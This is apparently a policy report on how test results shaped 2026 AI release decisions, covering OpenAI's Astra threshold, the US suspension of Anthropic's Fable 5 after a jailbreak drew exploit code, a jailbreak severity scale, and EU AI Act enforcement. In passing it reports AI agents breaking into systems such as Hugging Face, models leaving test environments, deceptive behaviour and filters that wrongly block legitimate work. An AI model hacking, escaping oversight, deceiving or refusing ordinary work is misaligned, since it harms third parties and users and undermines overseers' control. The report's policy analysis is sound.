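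OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. It limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. The safeguards could also mistakenly block ordinary users' legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The company released the model on 3 September, two days after the announcement.

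The trigger caused only part of the delay. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra. The company controlled the whole decision, from choosing the tests to judging that Astra had crossed the threshold and that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on further filters to catch what the model doesn't refuse, but a regulator might have set a different standard or waited for someone else to test the whole system.

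OpenAI could change the rule as well as apply it. Karnofsky described the version in force in 2024 as allowing further development only if a model's risk, after safeguards, was High or lower. The later version requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves more to judgement. On 18 August, while still assessing Astra, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework again (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The rewrite could make the rules stricter or looser without a regulator's consent.

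A developer may even welcome a trigger if the required response is not too burdensome, since Leicht argues that alarming results can also advertise the product. Astra's designation doesn't show that OpenAI would have announced a result that forced it to cancel the release. The two companies' policies also don't show how a contract with a regulator would have fared, because no regulator had given anything in return or had to approve a change.

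### The cost of waiting for evidence

A contingent agreement postpones a safeguard until there is a result, and critics see such delays as a familiar way to avoid regulation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* notes that defenders of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries spent years arguing that governments needed more evidence before acting. Some harms are also easier to measure than others, so a rule that depends on test results will tend to neglect harms that have no good test.

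People who want stronger evidence first also have a serious argument. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he said that rules had to rest on empirical evidence and science. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued the same year that governments should adopt highly committal policies only for risks that meet a high standard of evidence. In the worked example, people who hold this view would be right to oppose the unconditional duty, because it costs 100 and is worth only 80 even to a regulator that takes the danger seriously.

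*Pitfalls* replies by separating two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what companies may do, as a ban on a food ingredient does. Process rules require companies to produce or reveal information, as a nutrition label does, and usually cost much less. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the process rule produces the missing evidence. By this reasoning, a contingent agreement should require the developer to test and report from the start, whatever anyone believes about the risk, and make only the expensive safeguard depend on the results.

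Making the safeguard conditional on a test result doesn't help if the result comes too late. Suppose that waiting for the test allows some harm before the safeguard is ready, so that the safeguard is worth 120 instead of 160 if the model has the dangerous ability. If both sides think there is a 50% chance that the model has it, waiting has an expected gain of 10, while requiring the safeguard immediately has an expected loss of 20. At 90%, waiting has an expected gain of only 18, compared with 44 for requiring the safeguard immediately. With these numbers, the regulator should stop waiting once the chance exceeds about 71%. If the harm is irreversible and could come before the test, a conditional duty may be worth nothing.

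Another risk is that nobody acts when the evidence arrives. The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that someone writing triggers in 2020 might have chosen deceptive behaviour by an AI model as a reason to pause, and that models have since behaved deceptively but no pause followed. This could mean that people get used to each new danger, or that the triggers of 2020 would have been poor ones. Anthropic gave the second kind of explanation when it downgraded its own threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help, having concluded that the abilities it first described did not justify stricter safeguards.

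Some risks have no clear moment at which to act. Karnofsky thinks if-then commitments suit risks that could cause a few large catastrophes, such as a biological weapons attack. For harm that builds up through many small incidents, he suggests it may be better to watch for problems and respond to them than to set a trigger in advance.

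## What did evaluation results change in US release decisions in 2026?

In June 2026 the US government restricted a commercial AI model from Anthropic three days after its launch, because researchers had reported a way around its safeguards. The government and Anthropic had not agreed beforehand which test result would justify restrictions, or what Anthropic would have to do to get them lifted. They worked out terms over the next eighteen days, while the model was offline. Most public information about the talks comes from Anthropic or unnamed officials, so it is easier to establish what happened than why.

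### The agreements of May and the order of June

Anthropic's Mythos models first worried officials in the spring. From April, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations that manage critical infrastructure, through Project Glasswing. NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that Anthropic described the model as far ahead of others in cybersecurity, and that governments, banks and utility companies grew concerned.

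On 4 May, the White House was reportedly considering an executive order requiring government review of AI models before release. The next day, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Tom's Hardware noted in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that all five leading American developers had now accepted voluntary testing. The threat of compulsory review may have encouraged them to sign, but the timing is weak evidence of this because the administration had promised such partnerships the previous July.

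CAISI was in a weak position. It had no permanent legal standing, and its previous director, Collin Burns, had lost the post after four days. White House officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. In May, NIST, CAISI's parent body, described CAISI as the industry's main government contact for testing. But the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June gave the leading roles to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the agency for civilian cyber defence, and required them only to consult NIST.

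Press accounts of Trump's executive order on AI differ. Mitchell (2026) wrote in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that the order asks some companies to give the government 30 days to review their models before release. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) described government access up to 30 days before a broader release, "pending the federal review".

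*Executive Order 14409* (2026), as published in the Federal Register, is weaker than either account suggests. It sets thirty days as the maximum period of access, so a developer that offered a week would still meet its terms. The period ends when the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", who may receive it well before the public does. The developer can release the model before the government finishes its review, and the order prohibits using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

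Under the order, officials use a classified hacking benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer of a covered model may then give the government early access and help it choose the trusted partners, but is not required to do either. The if-then commitments discussed earlier, by contrast, create a duty when a model crosses a threshold.

These terms were milder than those in an unsigned draft, which had asked for 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Trump postponed a signing planned for 21 May, reportedly after lobbying calls from technology executives and his former AI adviser David Sacks.

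### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its filters redirected risky hacking requests to an older model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive work.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that its own staff, the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours before launch trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards. None found a "universal jailbreak", a single way of prompting the model that unlocks a wide range of dangerous help. Anthropic also maintains that the government explicitly approved the launch.

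Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, Fortune (2026) reported. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call already scheduled about something else. Axios' *"They screwed us": Personality clashes sent Anthropic's models offline* (2026) instead reports that he called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to express concern. At least five other companies had contacted officials by the next morning, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*.

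Officials asked the NSA to look at Amazon's findings and then felt they had "proof", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). They urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but did not agree to withdraw it.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an order under export control law, which limits the technology that foreigners may receive. The order barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order the first known use of export controls of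 its kind.

The executive order signed ten days earlier did not prevent this, because it left every agency's existing legal powers intact. The order created no licensing power, so a developer that read only the order would have underestimated what the government could do if voluntary talks failed.

### One report, two readings

Officials gave their version of the dispute to Axios and to FOX Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Sacks gave his in a post that Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) describes. Anthropic and people close to it disagreed on almost every point:

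| Question | Administration and Sacks | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the bypass? | Serious, because it let people operate a cyberweapon | Minor, because it unlocked only routine defensive work |
| Who accepted the risk at launch? | Anthropic, which knew that a bypass was possible | The government too, since it had approved the launch |
| How did Anthropic respond? | It refused to fix or withdraw the model | It replied within 15 minutes and then met officials every day |
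| What evidence did the government provide? | Findings that the NSA had looked at | Only a verbal description of one narrow bypass |

Officials and Anthropic judged the same finding by different standards. Officials focused on the fact that someone had got past the filters. Anthropic considered what an attacker would gain by doing so and concluded that it was almost nothing, because other models on the market would find the same flaws without any workaround. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, considered the flagged technique a normal tool of defenders and called the government's response wildly disproportionate.

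Anthropic's argument depends on its decision to make the filters block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin and distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak. A minor one unlocks only requests within that margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic put Amazon's finding in the minor category.

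If Anthropic was right, a rule against any bypass would penalise developers for caution. A developer with looser filters would have had no bypass to report, because its model would have answered Amazon's questions without one. But officials had a reason not to take Anthropic's word for it, since a developer could describe almost any failure as a breach of the margin.

The export controls also changed what Anthropic stood to lose if the talks failed. Suppose Fable 5 earned the company 10 units a week, and a stricter filter would annoy enough customers to reduce that by 3. While the model was on sale, Anthropic had no commercial reason to add a filter it thought unnecessary, unless it expected the government to act. Once the model was offline, adding the filter would raise its earnings from 0 to 7 units a week. Anthropic's later decision to add a filter is therefore weak evidence that it had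 come to see the bypass as dangerous.

### What Anthropic tested and changed

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon and gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce Fable 5's demonstration.

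The newsletter AI Central reported in *Reauthorized* that the jailbreak worked on every other frontier model. Anthropic had said something different on 12 June, that other models could find the flaws without any bypass. A bypass that worked everywhere would point to weak filters across the industry, whereas Anthropic's finding suggests that other developers had not thought the task worth blocking.

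Anthropic ran the comparison itself, had a great deal at stake, and did not publish the number of attempts. The comparison also covered only the answers Amazon had drawn out of Fable 5. Other models could match those answers, but the same technique might still extract something worse from Fable 5. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the hacking skills that set its Mythos models apart, but an outsider would need to rerun the tests to confirm this.

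Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. This figure doesn't cover other jailbreaks. If exactly 1% of attempts got through and each was independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the few replies that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The filter interrupts harmless programming work more often than before.

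According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published its own account. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, reportedly told it to stop releasing evaluation reports for national security reasons (ValueTheMarkets, *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*).

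If CAISI's praise covered the old safeguards, the government's testers thought highly of filters that senior officials had found inadequate. Cairncross and Bessent led the first talks, and the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, imposed the controls. It is unclear whether anyone consulted CAISI's testers before the 12 June decision.

### A settlement in two steps

Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply it to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign staff. In his letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick cited "significant progress" and the department's finding that appropriate safeguards were in place, but did not explain what those safeguards were. He kept the right to change the list at any time and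 to tighten the controls again.

The controls on both models were lifted on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Fable 6* quotes Lutnick as saying that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The executive order had ruled out creating an approval requirement, but Anthropic had spent eighteen days obtaining approval for the model.

At the same time, Anthropic responded to the dispute over one evaluation result by committing to share many more. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give the government earlier access to the models and their safeguards, and assign technical staff to work with the testers. It will tell officials about significant jailbreaks and let them test the new safeguards it builds in response. It will also provide computing power for government research. Some of this continued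 earlier work, and it is not clear which commitments the government demanded and which Anthropic volunteered.

*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce. The commitments set no minimum period for government testing and don't specify which test results would delay a launch, so another disputed finding could lead to the same argument.

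### Why the government changed its mind

AI Central credits the comparison with other models. But NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* reports that Amodei told officials the problem was narrow before the controls were imposed, and Anthropic published its first claims about other models that same evening. The controls stayed in place for another eighteen days, so the argument was not enough at first. It may have become more persuasive once Anthropic had tested more models and gone through the evidence with the government. That would fit the theory of cheap talk, in which officials have little reason to believe a claim until they can check it. However, Lutnick did not mention other developers' models in his public statement.

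The new filter matches the government's demands more closely. Sacks said officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model. American officials later told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg, whose report Fortune (2026) carried. If the comparison had convinced officials that the bypass was harmless, they would have had little reason to wait for a fix. Anthropic might still have built the filter because that was quicker than persuading them.

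At the first step, though, control over who used the model seems to have mattered more than the filter. Anthropic built the filter for Fable 5, but Lutnick's letter of 26 June cleared only Mythos 5, and only for organisations he had approved.

This is also relevant to a competing explanation of why the government acted. According to Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, the White House was partly reacting to a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said that officials never raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. A list of approved users would address that concern, but a better filter on Fable 5 would not. Lutnick's letter also mentions "diversion risks", meaning that technology might reach people who shouldn't have it. But that is a standard concern in export control, so the phrase is weak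 evidence for this explanation.

Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, also took over the talks from Amodei, whose safety views and past support for Kamala Harris had made him unpopular with the administration. One official told Axios that Anthropic had "screwed us" after some in government had argued for giving it a chance. Anthropic was also in court with the Pentagon, which had designated it a supply chain risk after the company refused to relax its limits on autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that this dispute had influenced the export controls. The talks reportedly became more technical under Brown, which may have led officials to consider the test results more fairly.

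Both sides also had practical reasons to settle. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public a few weeks earlier, at a valuation above $900 billion, and its best product was offline. The government had cut off American organisations and allies that used the models to defend their networks. These pressures help explain why they wanted a deal, but not why it included a new filter and more government testing.

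Between 12 and 30 June, Anthropic produced the comparison, built the filter, changed its negotiator and made new commitments, so nobody can measure the effect of each from the outcome alone. CAISI's report would help separate these effects, as would a dated record of what officials saw and when they softened their position. A similar case in which a developer offered a comparison but no new filter would help even more.

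### Agreeing on what counts as serious

Anthropic concluded that the industry lacked a common way to judge a jailbreak, which left governments with no agreed standard for when to act. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a scale with five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). A jailbreak's level depends on four scores:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
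- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little work it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

A jailbreak with no capability gain is at level 0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021 would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

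Amazon's finding would probably be at or near level 0 too, if Anthropic's comparison is right. The scale therefore builds in the standard that Anthropic had argued for in June. A regulator could reasonably object that this standard becomes more lenient as the market becomes more dangerous. If several developers released equally capable models with equally weak filters, a jailbreak of any one model would add little to what attackers could get from the others. Each jailbreak would get a low rating even if the regulator had good reason to act against all of them.

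Anthropic doubts that any developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, and it warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop almost all new releases. A common scale would at least show a developer and a regulator where they disagree. For example, they might accept the same scores for breadth and discoverability but disagree about which existing tools to use for comparison.

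### OpenAI's review

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in stages in June and July, is the nearest comparison. Axios reported in late June that the government had put an OpenAI model through reviews that the company called unsustainable. Axios did not name the model or give the reviews' findings, but the timing fits Sol's release.

In a staged release, a disputed result can delay the next stage without taking the product away from people who already depend on it. The developer also has less to lose from each disagreement. But every stage gives officials another chance to ask for more time, and OpenAI's complaint suggests that this was a real burden on the developer.

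It is unclear whether a test result decided when Sol moved from one stage to the next. The results may have been hard to use anyway, because METR's estimates of Sol's abilities varied enormously depending on how it treated cheating. The comparison therefore doesn't show that early government testing prevents disputes like the one over Fable 5, which the government had also tested before launch.

### The unpublished framework

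The administration finished the executive order's testing framework by its 1 August deadline and discussed it with companies at a staff-level meeting on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would see the details. Reports conflict on how much those companies had seen before the meeting. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details, but The Next Web reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had reviewed a draft. Both reports could be true if the draft was incomplete.

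The Next Web also reported that the benchmarks and the thresholds for covered models are classified, while the framework is unpublished but not classified. Keeping the questions secret protects the test, but there is less reason to hide the rules. A developer that doesn't know the threshold or what follows from crossing it cannot plan its safeguards or estimate how long a launch might take. Keeping the threshold secret makes it harder to tune a model to score just below it, but publishing the consequences of crossing it would not reveal the threshold.

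Secrecy also means that only some developers know the rules. Companies that weren't briefed would have to decide whether to join a scheme they hadn't seen. In Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, critics warn that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. A small developer might spend months on safeguards that the framework doesn't require, or learn of a problem just before its launch.

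Because the framework's text is unpublished, outsiders can't tell whether it would have prevented the Fable 5 dispute. To do so, it would have to cover problems that emerge after launch as well as testing beforehand. The executive order's access provisions cover only the period before release.

### The White House accord

Under the executive order, the government tests models itself. The accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September relies instead on each company's partnership with an outside auditor or evaluator.

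The accord does not require the employee-like access that Amodei and Altman had promised earlier in September. Two companies could therefore both meet the 31 December deadline even if their evaluators learn very different amounts. METR's access at Anthropic already appears broader than the access OpenAI has agreed with its assessors.

No penalty is known, so the main pressure on a company is the attention it would attract as the only one without an evaluator. That may be enough to get companies to sign contracts with evaluators, but it gives them less reason to choose one that is likely to find something awkward, or to let the evaluator report directly to the officials who negotiate over the next release.

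## What has the EU obtained with its power to demand results?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that withhold or misreport their test results, whereas the White House accord carries no known penalty. By late November, companies had answered a first round of questions, and OpenAI and Anthropic had sent incident reports. The Commission does not appear to have announced any orders, fines or tests of its own.

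### What developers must test and report

The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", meaning that their abilities could cause harm on a large scale, for example to public health or security. The main criterion is training with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). That is a tenth of the threshold in Illinois. The Future of Life Institute's copy of *Article 55* lists four duties for developers of such models:

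- Test them with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour, and document the tests.
- Assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that stem from development.
- Report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.
- Protect the model and its equipment against cyberattack.

New models have had to comply since August 2025, and models already on the market have until August 2027. The law requires every covered developer to test, so none can easily hide bad results by claiming to have none, as developers did in Dye's model. But Article 55 doesn't specify which tests to run or what score would keep a model off the market.

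The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) fills in some of the detail. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signatories face less paperwork because regulators assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

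Signatories to the Code of Practice must send the AI Office a Model Report before they put a model on the market, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says the report covers the risks the developer found, its safeguards, the model's behaviour and any external evaluations. Developers submit it through a European Commission platform that keeps it confidential, so most of the results the Code produces reach only the regulator. Article 55 does not require developers to wait for the AI Office's approval before release.

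The Code also requires independent external evaluators. According to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer is exempt if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, has said that the AI Act itself requires external testing of very capable models. But Article 55 doesn't mention outside testers, so a company that hadn't signed the Code could argue that good internal tests were enough.

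The Code sets fixed deadlines for reporting serious incidents, replacing "without undue delay". According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories must report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

### From a request to a fine

The Commission has four main powers over developers of general-purpose models. It can request information under the European Commission's text of *Article 91*, test a model under *Article 92*, request changes under *Article 93* and impose fines under *Article 101*:

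| Power | When the Commission can use it | What it can demand or impose |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | When it needs the information to assess compliance | Documents and answers by a set date |
| Its own evaluation (Article 92) | When the answers are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk | Access to the model, including its source code |
| Measures (Article 93) | When necessary and appropriate | Compliance with general duties, new safeguards, or restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |
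| Fine (Article 101) | When a developer breaks the rules intentionally or negligently | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission doesn't have to use these powers in a set order. It can fine a company just for giving an incomplete answer or refusing access, but it must first let the company respond to its findings. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

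A vague answer is risky for the developer in another way, because it gives the Commission grounds to test the model itself. But a frank answer may not be enough for the Commission to act on, because Article 93 lets it request new safeguards only if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". If a developer reported that its filters often failed, the Commission would still have to run an evaluation before requiring better ones. Oddly, the article doesn't set this condition for restricting or recalling a model, though a court would probably expect strong evidence for such a drastic step.

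*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission's evaluations would work. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can ask for every level of access that a developer's employees have, including to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. On paper, this is broader than METR's access at Anthropic, which excludes the design of the models. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record its tests, which would keep the questions secret from the company.

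In an emergency, the Commission can block a model before opening formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage, for instance to health or safety, and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. A developer planning a European launch therefore risks more than the maximum fine if talks fail.

Article 93 also allows settlements. If a developer offers to add safeguards during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This resembles the earlier screening example, where a developer accepted conditions to avoid a proceeding. The developer could not later change the commitment on its own, the way Anthropic changed its own policy. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can reopen a closed proceeding if the company breaks its commitment, if it gave misleading information, or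 if the model's risks change significantly. A developer that hid a bad result to get mild terms could therefore lose them, and an honest developer could also see its case reopened if its model's risks changed.

Developers may still fear that a frank answer will lead to a fine. Articles 91 and 101 contain no protection like the one the Australian committee proposed for information that companies must hand over. However, the Commission must take a company's commitments into account when it sets a fine.

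### Before the powers applied

The Commission could not enforce the new duties in their first year. An AI Office official said in March 2026 that some smaller developers had been forthcoming but larger ones were hesitant to share information, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported for the news service MLex. They were hesitant even about a summary of their training data, which the law already required.

In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. The Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Mythos, but its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the talks were not far enough along for him to speculate about access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that he avoided the question when a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access to Mythos. It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic had refused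 a request or never received one.

Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Anthropic had offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, before August. It is not publicly known whether ENISA then tested Mythos, but both companies had now offered an EU body access to a model without a binding request.

On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had also told them about their agents' break-ins, including the one at Hugging Face, before the incidents became public (Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026)). The companies volunteered this information before the Commission had the power to fine them for staying silent.

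### After 2 August

The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that they had gone to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests, one about safety and security and another to more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. By this account, far fewer than 30 developers had to explain their safety testing, and the Commission has not published how many did.

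The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but cash's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later identified OpenAI and Anthropic among them. The safety questions covered how developers protect models from theft, what access they give external evaluators, how they act on the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor models after release (Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*). The answers could help the Commission judge an evaluation result, for example by showing whether evaluators had enough access to find the problems they were looking for.

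In September, the Commission said it was building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission did not say which models it would test.

By October, lawyers were disputing whether the Act covered the summer's incidents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some legal experts think the Act applies only to models on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face incident.

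The Act's text gives some support to both sides. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or development before release. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that stem from development, which would be hard without looking at unreleased models. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release, which the narrower reading would rule out.

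If the companies' lawyers argued for the narrower reading and courts agreed, reports about unreleased models would be voluntary, and the Commission would have to avoid discouraging them. If courts sided with the Commission, a company that failed to report an escape could face a fine. Each side can read the law in its own favour, and in the mock lawsuits this made people less likely to settle.

In early November, Virkkunen said that companies had answered the first requests and that the AI Office was analysing the replies. The office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions the previous Friday. She told reporters in Lisbon that both had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*). One reason she gave was that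 companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, which limits how much a reporting deadline can help.

In its new questions, the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where in the EU they had effects, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and safety practices. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk's issue of 24 November mentions no formal investigation. Punto Informatico called the requests an investigation, but Virkkunen described them as the usual first step, after which the Commission could open one.

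### What the law changed

The clearest change is that the Commission can now set the questions and the deadline. It sent its first requests within four weeks of gaining the power, and companies had replied by early November. But two months is slow for a regulator that wants to influence a release. OpenAI announced Astra's capability level and released the model within three days.

There is less public evidence of better access. Both offers of access to a model came before August, and the Commission has not said that it has tested either model. The November questions show that the information it receives is still incomplete. Developers may have become more careful about testing and reporting, but the Commission was still asking them what they had changed.

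The legal power could also have had an effect before August. Companies knew when it would begin, so OpenAI may have offered access in May partly to start the relationship well. If so, comparing the months before and after August would understate the law's effect. Alternatively, OpenAI may have wanted to look more cooperative than Anthropic, or to get Europe's help protecting its systems from hackers.

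The July break-ins are another complication, because they became public just before the powers applied. They gave the Commission more to ask about and gave companies a reason to help whatever the law required. Other things changed as well. The AI Office was hiring 38 more people, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, and American export controls in June had shown how quickly a government could take a model off the market. In May the Commission was discussing access to particular models, while in August it asked for written information about how companies work.

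The training-data summaries might be a cleaner test. The duty to publish them already existed in March, when large developers were hesitant, and hacking incidents have little to do with the summaries. If many of the 30 or more companies published theirs soon after the August requests, the power to fine companies would be a likely cause. That would show that the law can get companies to disclose information, but not that it can get them to disclose a bad evaluation result.

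### Disagreements about the powers

The Commission sees the developers' cooperation as proof that the law works. Regnier said in May that OpenAI's offer "shows once again that the EU was right to pass the legislation". The Decoder instead concluded from the same events that European regulators depend on companies volunteering access. That was a fair description of May, when the Commission could not demand access. It has had that power since August, but until it uses it, nobody can tell how quickly a reluctant company would comply or whether the company would go to court.

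Others doubt that the AI Office can check what it receives. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament. The signatories note that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results and computing power. They also want it to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

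As in Illinois, a fine deters concealment only if discovery is likely enough. A hypothetical developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million. It could gain €200 million by hiding a bad result, but would lose that gain and pay the full fine if the Commission found out. Hiding the result would be profitable unless the chance of discovery were at least 25%. If the AI Office could check so few claims that the chance was only 10%, the fine would have to be €1.8 billion to deter concealment, three times the legal maximum.

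Before the summer's expansion, the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of whom had technical backgrounds. Those numbers don't show whether the office could evaluate several frontier models at once, but three investigators at OpenAI could not read all the evidence about one incident in six days. The European Commission says the office has also sought outside contractors, including some to evaluate AI agents.

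The Commission can also appoint independent experts, but finding them may be difficult. The implementing regulation requires it to consider any contracts candidates have had with a developer in the past year. Evaluators usually gain experience with frontier models by working with the companies that build them, so the best-qualified candidates are likely to have such ties. The regulation does not automatically exclude them, so the Commission must weigh skill against independence in each case.

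*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) describes a problem that even a well-staffed office would face. The Code requires developers to justify their criteria for acceptable risk, but largely lets them choose those criteria and decide how much justification is enough. Some choices that look technical are judgements about which mistakes are worse.

Her main example is how OpenAI counted refusals when it tested what GPT-6 Astra could do. If the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI counted this as a success, assuming the model could have done it. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 hacking tasks, refuses 30 and fails 30. OpenAI's method would give it 70%. Counting refusals as failures would give 40%, and leaving them out would give about 57%. OpenAI's choice is the cautious one, but a regulator comparing Astra with a rival's model would need to know whether the rival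 counted refusals the same way.

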